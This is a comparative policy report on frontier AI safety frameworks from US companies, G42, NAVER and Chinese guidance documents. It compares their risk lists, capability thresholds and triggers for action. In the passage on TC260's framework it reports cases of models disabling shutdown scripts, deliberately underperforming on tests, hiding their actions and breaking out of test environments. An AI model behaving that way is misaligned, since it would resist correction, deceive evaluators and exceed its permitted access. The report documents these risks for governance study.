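# Comparing the content of non-Western and US frontier safety frameworks

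## Which documents are being compared?

A frontier safety framework is a document that an AI developer writes and publishes to explain how it finds and manages severe risks from its most capable models. These general-purpose systems at the leading edge of the field are known as frontier AI. Severe risks involve harm on the scale of a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

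Nine of the twelve frameworks come from US-owned developers, including London-based Google DeepMind. A tenth comes from Cohere, a Canadian company. The other two come from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and NAVER, a South Korean internet company. None comes from a Chinese developer, so comparing Chinese and American practice requires relying partly on other kinds of Chinese documents.

### The parts of a framework

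The frameworks differ in layout, but their reasoning follows much the same order. Biological weapons are a convenient example to illustrate it.

A developer first names the harms it will watch for and describes a threat model for each, meaning a plausible route from the AI model to the catastrophe. METR found that the most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For misuse by people, developers usually measure uplift, which is the extra help a model gives someone attempting harm, compared with the tools they already have. A model that only repeats a microbiology textbook gives very little uplift. Developers choose different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in a passage that METR reproduces, counts assistance beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),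 in its threshold for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its example of a baseline. Under the later baseline, help that the models of 2023 could already give does not count as uplift.

The next step is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Testers may compare the model's answers to biology questions with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help. METR reports that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet using uplift trials, tests of automated work on acquiring pathogens, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. Because a weak test can make a strong model look harmless, developers promise elicitation in many frameworks, which means trying hard to draw out the model's full ability. This promise can be hard to keep. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its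 own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

The results matter because the framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

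A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Some safeguards apply when people use the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who gets access, and monitoring for abuse. Others protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals, so a thief could bypass every filter the developer had installed. G42's public summary lists the two kinds separately, with four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. The lowest security level allows for open-source release, which makes the weights public.

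The person or body with decision authority then decides whether the model is safe enough to develop further or release. At Anthropic, this authority lies with the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, while NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) gives the board of directors the final word on AI safety matters. The next step is disclosure. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages redacted. Finally, a framework includes a procedure for revising it, because the tests and the threats keep changing.

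METR looked for nine common elements in twelve frameworks and found all nine in six of them, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and an update procedure, but only nine include capability thresholds. The three without thresholds were Cohere's, NVIDIA's and the version of NAVER's then in force. A definition that required thresholds would exclude NAVER, which is half of the non-Western side. The broader definition includes NAVER, so the comparison has to explain why its framework had no threshold.

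### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19 of that year. These policies then spread much more widely through diplomacy. In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, joint hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Most of the sixteen were American. The others included Samsung Electronics and NAVER from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more companies joined later.

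Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The full text, available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered undertakings. Signatories agree to assess risks across the life of a model, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. They agree to explain how they chose these thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. They must also describe how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds them. If no safeguard is sufficient, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. The remaining undertakings concern upkeep and openness, such as assigning staff and resources and explaining what part outsiders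 play in judging the risks.

The commitments give companies considerable discretion. A signatory may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The text does not provide for inspections or penalties.

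Companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their "home governments" as appropriate. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters, so Anthropic would consult the US government, G42 the UAE government and Z.ai the Chinese government. Two companies could therefore comply fully and still end up with thresholds shaped by very different officials.

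### Who has published a framework

Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the signatories' documents, listed six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Inflection from the United States. It placed IBM and Samsung between these two groups. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI models that run on phones or other appliances.

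Ten of the thirteen Western signatories had published a safety framework, compared with two of the seven from Asia and the Gulf. A more generous count would include Samsung's document as a third, but METR left it off its list of published policies.

G42 announced its framework on February 6, 2025, just before the French summit. G42 (2025) linked it to the Seoul commitments and to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed at an earlier summit in Britain. The company worked on the framework with METR and with SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI developers manage risk.

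Three large South Korean developers, LG, Kakao and SK Telecom, are not among the twenty signatories, and METR lists no framework from any of them. They may still have one, because METR built its index around the signatories and could easily have missed a safety policy from a company that never signed, particularly one available only in Korean.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report by an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2026 that the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework. The institute collected its evidence up to June 3, so the finding does not cover documents issued after that date. A table of eight companies, apparently from an earlier edition of the index, seems to list Z.ai as having a published framework, with implementation in progress. But METR's index of December 2025 lists no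 such document, and the institute's 2026 finding is explicit, so Z.ai probably had no public framework by mid-2026.

A company without a framework may still do safety work. The same 2026 index credits Z.ai with some incident-response arrangements and with measures against threats from models in internal use. It describes a two-layered approach at Alibaba, divided between the team that builds the Qwen models and the group's security team. But neither company has published a document that states in advance what finding would make it hold a model back.

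### The Chinese stand-in documents

Three Chinese texts can fill part of the gap. None is a company framework, and each gives a different kind of evidence, so they are called "stand-in documents" here.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is the closest in form to a company framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, first published it in July 2025. It covers the same matters as a company framework, including thresholds and safeguards, so the two can be compared provision by provision. It is meant for developers in general. It is good evidence of what informed Chinese specialists think a framework should contain, but it doesn't show that Alibaba or DeepSeek has adopted any of it. It may reveal more about practice at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models.

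The AIIA commitments, by contrast, show which developers have publicly accepted safety duties. China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with official backing, coordinated these voluntary commitments in December 2024, and companies signed them. Because the duties are general, a signature does not show where a developer sets its risk thresholds or who inside the company would enforce them.

The third text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it sets out the risks that the authorities want the whole industry to manage and the measures they favour. It shows what officials are likely to tell a Chinese developer, but not how any one developer responds.

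A Chinese company may ignore a strong provision in a stand-in document, or may apply one without announcing it, even if all three documents lack it. Only the AIIA commitments link a provision to a named developer.

### Versions and legal status

The American documents change quickly, and a comparison can go out of date within months. METR's survey of December 2025 quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced it on February 24, 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite, and has revised the text four more times since. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still showed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the newest. Before the rewrite, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.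 Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, though it expects to meet them for two of the thresholds, those on known types of chemical and biological weapons and on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been steadier. Version 2 dates from April 15, 2025, and the company was still applying the framework in the summer of 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might meet the highest threshold for cyberattack capability, OpenAI announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

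Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR's survey found only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks in Meta's framework. By July 2026, the institute cited provisions on loss of control in Meta's framework, meaning a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Statements about Meta based on the older text may therefore be wrong today.

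California's Senate Bill 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a document that began as a voluntary pledge can now also fulfil a legal requirement. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the law in separate documents. Similarly, OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to address the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, while describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

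The choice between OpenAI's two texts affects what a reader finds. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber offence and weapons. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework could wrongly conclude that OpenAI has no tier for loss of control.

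The table lists the latest version identified for each document. If METR's survey is the only source for a document's version, the table gives the survey's date, and a newer version may exist.

| Issuer and country | Document | Version and date | Language and length | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | English, about 17 pages plus appendices | Voluntary |
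| OpenAI, US | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | English | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, US | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | English, about 20 pages | Written to meet Californian and EU rules |
| Google DeepMind, UK (US-owned) | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, December 2025 survey | English, at least 10 pages | Company policy |
| Meta, US | Frontier AI Framework | December 2025 survey; fuller text by July 2026 | English, at least 15 pages in the older text | Company policy |
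| Microsoft, US | Frontier Governance Framework | December 2025 survey | English, at least 11 pages | Company policy |
| Amazon, US | Frontier Model Safety Framework | December 2025 survey | English | Company policy |
| xAI, US | Risk Management Framework | December 2025 survey | English | Company policy |
| NVIDIA, US | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | December 2025 survey | English | Company policy |
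| G42, UAE | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 6, 2025 | English | Voluntary |
| NAVER, South Korea | AI Safety Framework ("Beta") | June 2024 | English version available | Voluntary |
| NAVER, South Korea | AI Safety Framework 2.0 | July 7, 2026 | English, 13 pages | Company policy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, China | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (stand-in) | First published July 2025 | Chinese and English | Proposal to developers |
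| AI Industry Alliance, China | AIIA commitments (stand-in) | December 2024 | Chinese | Voluntary pledge by companies |
| TC260, China | AI Safety Governance Framework (stand-in) | 3.0, September 2026 | Chinese | Official guidance |

NAVER has two rows because its two documents are of different kinds. The 2024 document covers loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons, much as a US framework might. The 2026 document is about services. NAVER gives two reasons for the change: it now combines its own models with other companies' in services that tens of millions of people use, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The 2026 document sorts risks by whom they affect (users, the wider public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination).

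This second text may no longer fit the definition of a frontier safety framework. It covers danger to life, but its unit of analysis is a service, such as a shopping agent or a search feature, and the strictness of the safeguards depends more on where and how widely people use the service than on what the underlying model can do. It belongs in the comparison because it succeeds a document written under the Seoul commitments and shows the direction one of the two non-Western publishers has taken. METR's findings about NAVER, including that the company sets conditions for halting a deployment, all describe the 2024 text.

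## Which risks do the frameworks cover?

METR's December 2025 survey includes a table of the threat models in all twelve frameworks. All but Cohere's cover biological weapons, and all but NAVER's 2024 text cover cyberattack in some form. Six frameworks, all American, cover automated AI research. Three have a category for loss of control or for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list the manipulation of people, and only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination.

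Parts of METR's table are now out of date. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyber operations or for radiological and nuclear weapons, but it adds one for misaligned systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) merges two risk domains that the company used to keep separate. OpenAI has a second document with a different list of risks. METR's table uses NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), which now has a successor with a new taxonomy.

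The matrix below includes these changes and adds two Chinese stand-in documents, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and the Shanghai framework. The AIIA commitments have no row because they consist of general duties. "Yes" means the document lists the category, "partly" means it covers a piece of the category or treats it under another heading, and a dash means it does not list the category.

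| Document | Biological and chemical weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control or misalignment | Manipulation | Discrimination | Content or social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – |
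| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Magic | Biological only | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
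| Cohere (Canada) | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Biological only | – | Yes | – | Possible addition | Possible addition | – | – |
| NAVER, 2024 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| NAVER, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 (stand-in) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| TC260, version 3.0 (stand-in) | In version 2.0 | In version 2.0 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

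The rows for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere and Magic (an American start-up that builds coding models) follow METR's survey, except for Meta's entry on loss of control, which comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 findings.

### How the US developers and G42 choose their risks

Google DeepMind explains most clearly how it chooses which risks to cover. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. The framework excludes harms without such a path, even common ones, and complements Google's other AI policies, which cover everyday harms.

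OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's news article *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women would probably not qualify. The harm is plausible and measurable, but employers discriminated long before they had AI, and a court can order a remedy. Three areas of capability currently meet all five conditions. OpenAI also has "Research Categories", so a subject missing from the tracked list may still be under study.

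OpenAI's second list, in the Frontier Governance Framework, covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Harmful manipulation is on the list but doesn't fit that description well, because an influence campaign works on many people over weeks and rarely has one identifiable incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and describes levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

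Anthropic's framework focuses on still larger harms. It generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats, the fundamental destabilisation of global systems and harms of similar severity. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for instance, concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could very quickly lead to the other threats.

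Anthropic may well do more about cyberattacks than the dash in the matrix suggests, since this policy is only one of its safety documents. Google DeepMind apparently still relies on a single document, as a member of the research group GovAI notes in the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

G42 follows the same approach with a shorter list. In the passages that METR quotes, the company presents biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as an "initial list" of capabilities to monitor. The biological entry covers models that enable someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon, and models that help design novel weapons that could do substantially more damage. G42 also discusses biological design tools, which are specialised AI models for work such as designing proteins. It acknowledges that there is less research on how to test these tools,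 but considers it critical to develop measures for them. The list does not include chemical weapons, which most US lists pair with biological ones.

The public summary of G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* mentions "autonomous operation" and "advanced manipulation" as possible future additions for high-impact uses. G42 is therefore aware of loss of control as a risk, but has not set a threshold that would require it to act.

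### Disagreements among the US lists

The US developers disagree on which paths matter. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA use the standard label CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI also uses it in its second document, but the levels it describes beyond minor help cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that building a working nuclear weapon takes fissile material, special equipment and knowledge, much of it classified, and concludes that it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. A "yes" under nuclear weapons may therefore mean a developed threat model at one company and little more than use of the acronym at another.

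The frameworks also differ in how they separate automated research from loss of control. Anthropic has a separate threshold for each. OpenAI's second document treats self-improvement as one way people could lose control, alongside deception and misalignment. Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy". Magic lists it next to autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself across servers and keep itself running.

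Within a year, Google DeepMind reduced the number of domains in its framework by one but came to treat misalignment more fully. In the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version METR used, misalignment had its own section, but the company called its approach exploratory and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In April 2026 it merged misalignment with AI research, presumably because the threat models and safeguards are similar, according to the GovAI post. It also added criteria for accepting the remaining risk and a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out serious damage to human control. The GovAI author finds the definition of that level too vague.

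### NAVER's two taxonomies

In 2024, NAVER divided the harms feared from AI into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control, in unusually sweeping terms, as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Anthropic's misalignment threshold, by comparison, is AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. NAVER described misuse as using an AI system to develop hazardous biochemical weapons, or otherwise using it against its original purpose. The phrase "against its original purpose" could cover almost anything, including cyberattacks.

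NAVER's testing already covered more than these two categories. In April 2024 it held a public red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The seven subjects included cyberattacks, disinformation, human rights violations and discrimination. None of these four is a category in the framework NAVER published two months later.

The 2026 text replaces the two categories with a nine-cell grid that combines the three groups NAVER protects with the three values at stake for them. Reviewers use the cells as a starting point when they examine a service. NAVER does not describe a threat model for each cell, and it is unclear what some cells would cover. It explains physical safety in terms of users and the public, and discrimination in terms of persons, so it is hard to tell, for example, what would count as a physical injury to the AI service ecosystem.

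Biochemical weapons no longer appear by name. An attack using them would fall under the life and physical safety of members of society, in the same cell as a household robot that injures a visitor. The grid identifies whom to protect, but it includes no instruction to test a model's knowledge of how to culture a pathogen.

NAVER's new taxonomy omits loss of control entirely. NAVER writes that the taxonomy builds on the misuse risks of 2024, but doesn't explain why it dropped the other half. The shift from models to services may explain the omission, since a reviewer of a shopping agent would naturally consider harm to its customers, while the disempowerment of humanity is a concern about powerful models in general. The closest passage concerns AI agents that reason and act autonomously within the scope users have delegated. Under the present grid, an agent that exceeded its instructions and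 emptied a customer's bank account would count as a harm to economic value, but people's gradual loss of power over AI systems has no obvious place. NAVER promises to examine risks that need new definitions as its services change, so the category could return.

### The Chinese lists

TC260 also starts from AI in use, but its list of risks is far longer than NAVER's and includes loss of control. It divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in a particular setting. Derivative risks are the wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

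The inherent class includes hallucination (models making things up), biased algorithms, poorly labelled training data and leaks of personal information. It also includes risks specific to closed or open models. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety mechanisms. Users may remove the safety mechanisms from open models, and the developer cannot repair every copy already in circulation. Another entry covers countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This is a risk to the AI industry itself, and no US framework in METR's table has an equivalent.

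The same class includes a passage on models that behave unexpectedly. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire system privileges and outside resources without permission, get around safety protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites three kinds of case from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and entered real external systems. TC260 does not name the models, so the passage is better evidence of what Chinese experts take seriously than of how often such behaviour occurs. Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness covers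 a similar risk.

The application class has sections on AI agents, on robots and other embodied AI, and on network security. TC260's concerns about robots include emotional dependence and manipulation, which are more personal than the influence campaigns in OpenAI's list. The network security section separates two dangers that most US lists combine. The first is that attackers use AI to launch complex attacks with instructions in ordinary language. The second is that an agent oversteps the rules while trying to complete a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack by itself and breaks into a system without being asked. TC260 reports that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own and have broken through the limits of test environments.

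TC260 has no separate class for automated AI research, but in the preface it describes signs that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI research because of much the same worry.

The most detailed account of weapons risks covers the previous edition, version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyse in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They found a warning that AI systems could spread knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, including to extremist groups. They also found new material on falling demand for traditional labour and on the erosion of people's capacity for independent learning and research.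 They count nearly thirty risks in all and consider it unclear how the Chinese Communist Party ranks them. Political content has so far driven China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that priority to change.

The Shanghai framework is closer to the American lists. Its first edition, from July 2025, sorts frontier risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory used it to assess existing models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last four concern what models might do on their own. No company in METR's table lists collusion as a threat model.

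### What a count of categories measures

The number of entries in a framework does not show how specifically it covers weapons risks. TC260 has by far the most entries, with seventeen in its inherent class and at least eleven more in its sections on agents, embodied AI and network security. NAVER's grid has nine cells, Google DeepMind's framework has four domains and G42's has two. NAVER's grid does not mention weapons, but one of G42's domains describes specifically how a model could help a beginner make a weapon.

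The totals also depend on how finely each framework divides the risks. Anthropic has four thresholds, but two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. xAI treats loss of control as one category, while TC260 includes it in all three of its classes, as a defect in models, as autonomous attacks by agents and as an eventual escape from human control.

More fundamentally, the documents have different purposes. The US developers and G42 want to identify the few abilities that should make them stop and add protection, so a long list would defeat that aim. TC260 gives regulators and companies across a whole economy a catalogue to work from, and NAVER gives its service teams a checklist, so omitting a common harm from either would be a serious fault. Both also grade a system's risk partly by how people use it. TC260 considers the application, the level of intelligence and the scale of use,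 while NAVER considers the field, the breadth of use and the likely impact.

The documents would classify the same event differently. TC260 describes an agent that disables the script meant to shut it down. Google DeepMind would consider this case under stealth and misalignment, and OpenAI under loss of control in its second document. G42 has only a possible future category for it, and NAVER's 2026 grid covers it only if someone suffers bodily harm, financial loss or discrimination as a result. The pattern is almost reversed for the hiring tool that rejects qualified women. TC260, NAVER, NVIDIA and Cohere all have a category for it, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic deal with such harms in policies outside their frameworks.

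## What findings trigger action?

The frameworks and the Chinese stand-in documents use five kinds of trigger to determine when a developer must act on a listed risk: a capability threshold, an early-warning line below it, an increase in computing power, a calendar date, and a risk grade that depends on how people use the system. Several documents combine two or more triggers because each can miss something.

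### What each trigger measures

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which comes closest to the danger itself, but it is only as reliable as the tests used to check it, and sometimes even careful testers cannot decide whether a model has crossed it. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That month Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

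An early-warning line below the threshold gives the developer time to prepare safeguards and makes a model less likely to pass the threshold unnoticed between tests. Google DeepMind calls its version an alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the distance at a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency) and promised tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning line at one test would therefore still be below the threshold at the next.

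This arithmetic assumes that the developer can predict how a sixfold increase will affect a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict the distance with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

A compute trigger is based on how much compute is used to train a model. The developer knows this figure before training ends, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous answer. But a model's abilities do not rise in proportion to compute. Better training data or a new software tool can make a model much more useful to an attacker with little extra compute, while a far larger training run may add no abilities relevant to weapons. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, but the developer has to estimate the adjustment.

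Testing on fixed dates catches gradual improvements that need little compute, such as better prompting. It misses a jump that comes the day after a test, and the deadlines can make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and said the delay had let its staff draw out the model's abilities more fully. It then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

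A risk grade based on use measures exposure, which depends on where a system operates, how much it does by itself and how many people rely on it. It can flag a mediocre model used in a hospital, even though the model would not reach any capability threshold. It works less well for a very capable model with few users. Before release, a model has no public users, but someone could steal its weights, or it could cause damage inside the developer's own network.

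### Thresholds for biological misuse

Most biological thresholds are slight variations on one idea, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. A model meets the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The table shows how the wording varies. Its entries for G42, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the texts that METR reproduces, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

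| Threshold | Key words | Whose ability? | Compared with what? | How severe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | "only introductory biology experience" | An individual near the start of learning biology | Not stated | A biological weapon, of any size |
| G42, novel weapons | "substantially greater potential for damage" | Not stated | Presumably existing weapons | More damaging than that comparison |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "basic technical backgrounds" | Individuals or groups, for example with an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
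| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | For example, a world with only the best models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | An expert, or the model working without human intervention | Not stated | For the expert, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous US class |
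| Google DeepMind, level 1 | "expected harm at severe scale" | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale", without a figure |

Who receives the help affects how early a threshold applies. A model must be more capable to get a beginner to a working weapon than a science graduate, so G42's choice of a beginner makes its threshold harder to cross. But G42 counts "providing detailed advice" as help and does not require the help to be significant, which makes the threshold easier to cross. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing how G42 would test whether a model has crossed the threshold.

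Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires much more of the model. The model must enable a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes to complete every step from designing an agent to deploying it. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that solved the design problem would apparently remain below the threshold if the team still could not produce or spread the agent. Anthropic revised this wording in May 2026 to follow the threat it had in mind more closely.

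Google DeepMind's wording depends on expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Expected harm would rise by 20 deaths a year. Someone could call that increase severe because the attack would be enormous, or not severe because 20 is a small number. The quoted wording does not settle this, and the company would have to estimate both the probability and the damage.

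None of these definitions includes a test and a score that would show the line was crossed. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether it was. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework for containing almost nothing about the evaluations. Readers have to look for them in system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes alongside its models.

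xAI does give a number. In the text that METR quotes, the company will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders could check this more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance". However, it measures how often the model refuses and leaves open how much the model could help someone who had found a way around the refusals.

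### Thresholds for cyberattack

Thresholds for cyberattack vary more in wording than thresholds for biology. Anthropic's current policy has no cyberattack threshold. The earlier version 2.2, which METR quotes, listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate. Anthropic said then that the right threshold was unclear and that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same capabilities.

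G42's threshold covers automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Every target is one or the other, so the threshold depends on what counts as "powerful" and "critical damage". G42 does not describe a human attacker or compare the model with existing tools.

OpenAI specifies the target and the degree of automation. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given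 only a broad goal. Neither level includes a figure for damage, though the same framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

G42's threshold could therefore apply earlier than OpenAI's. A model that automated a damaging attack on an unsecured water plant would seem to cross G42's threshold. It might not reach OpenAI's High level, because the plant would not be a hardened target and the attack might not require a new vulnerability.

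Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework again bases its cyber threshold on expected harm. A model meets the threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale. The threshold doesn't specify the attacker or the baseline, although the company's biological threshold specifies both.

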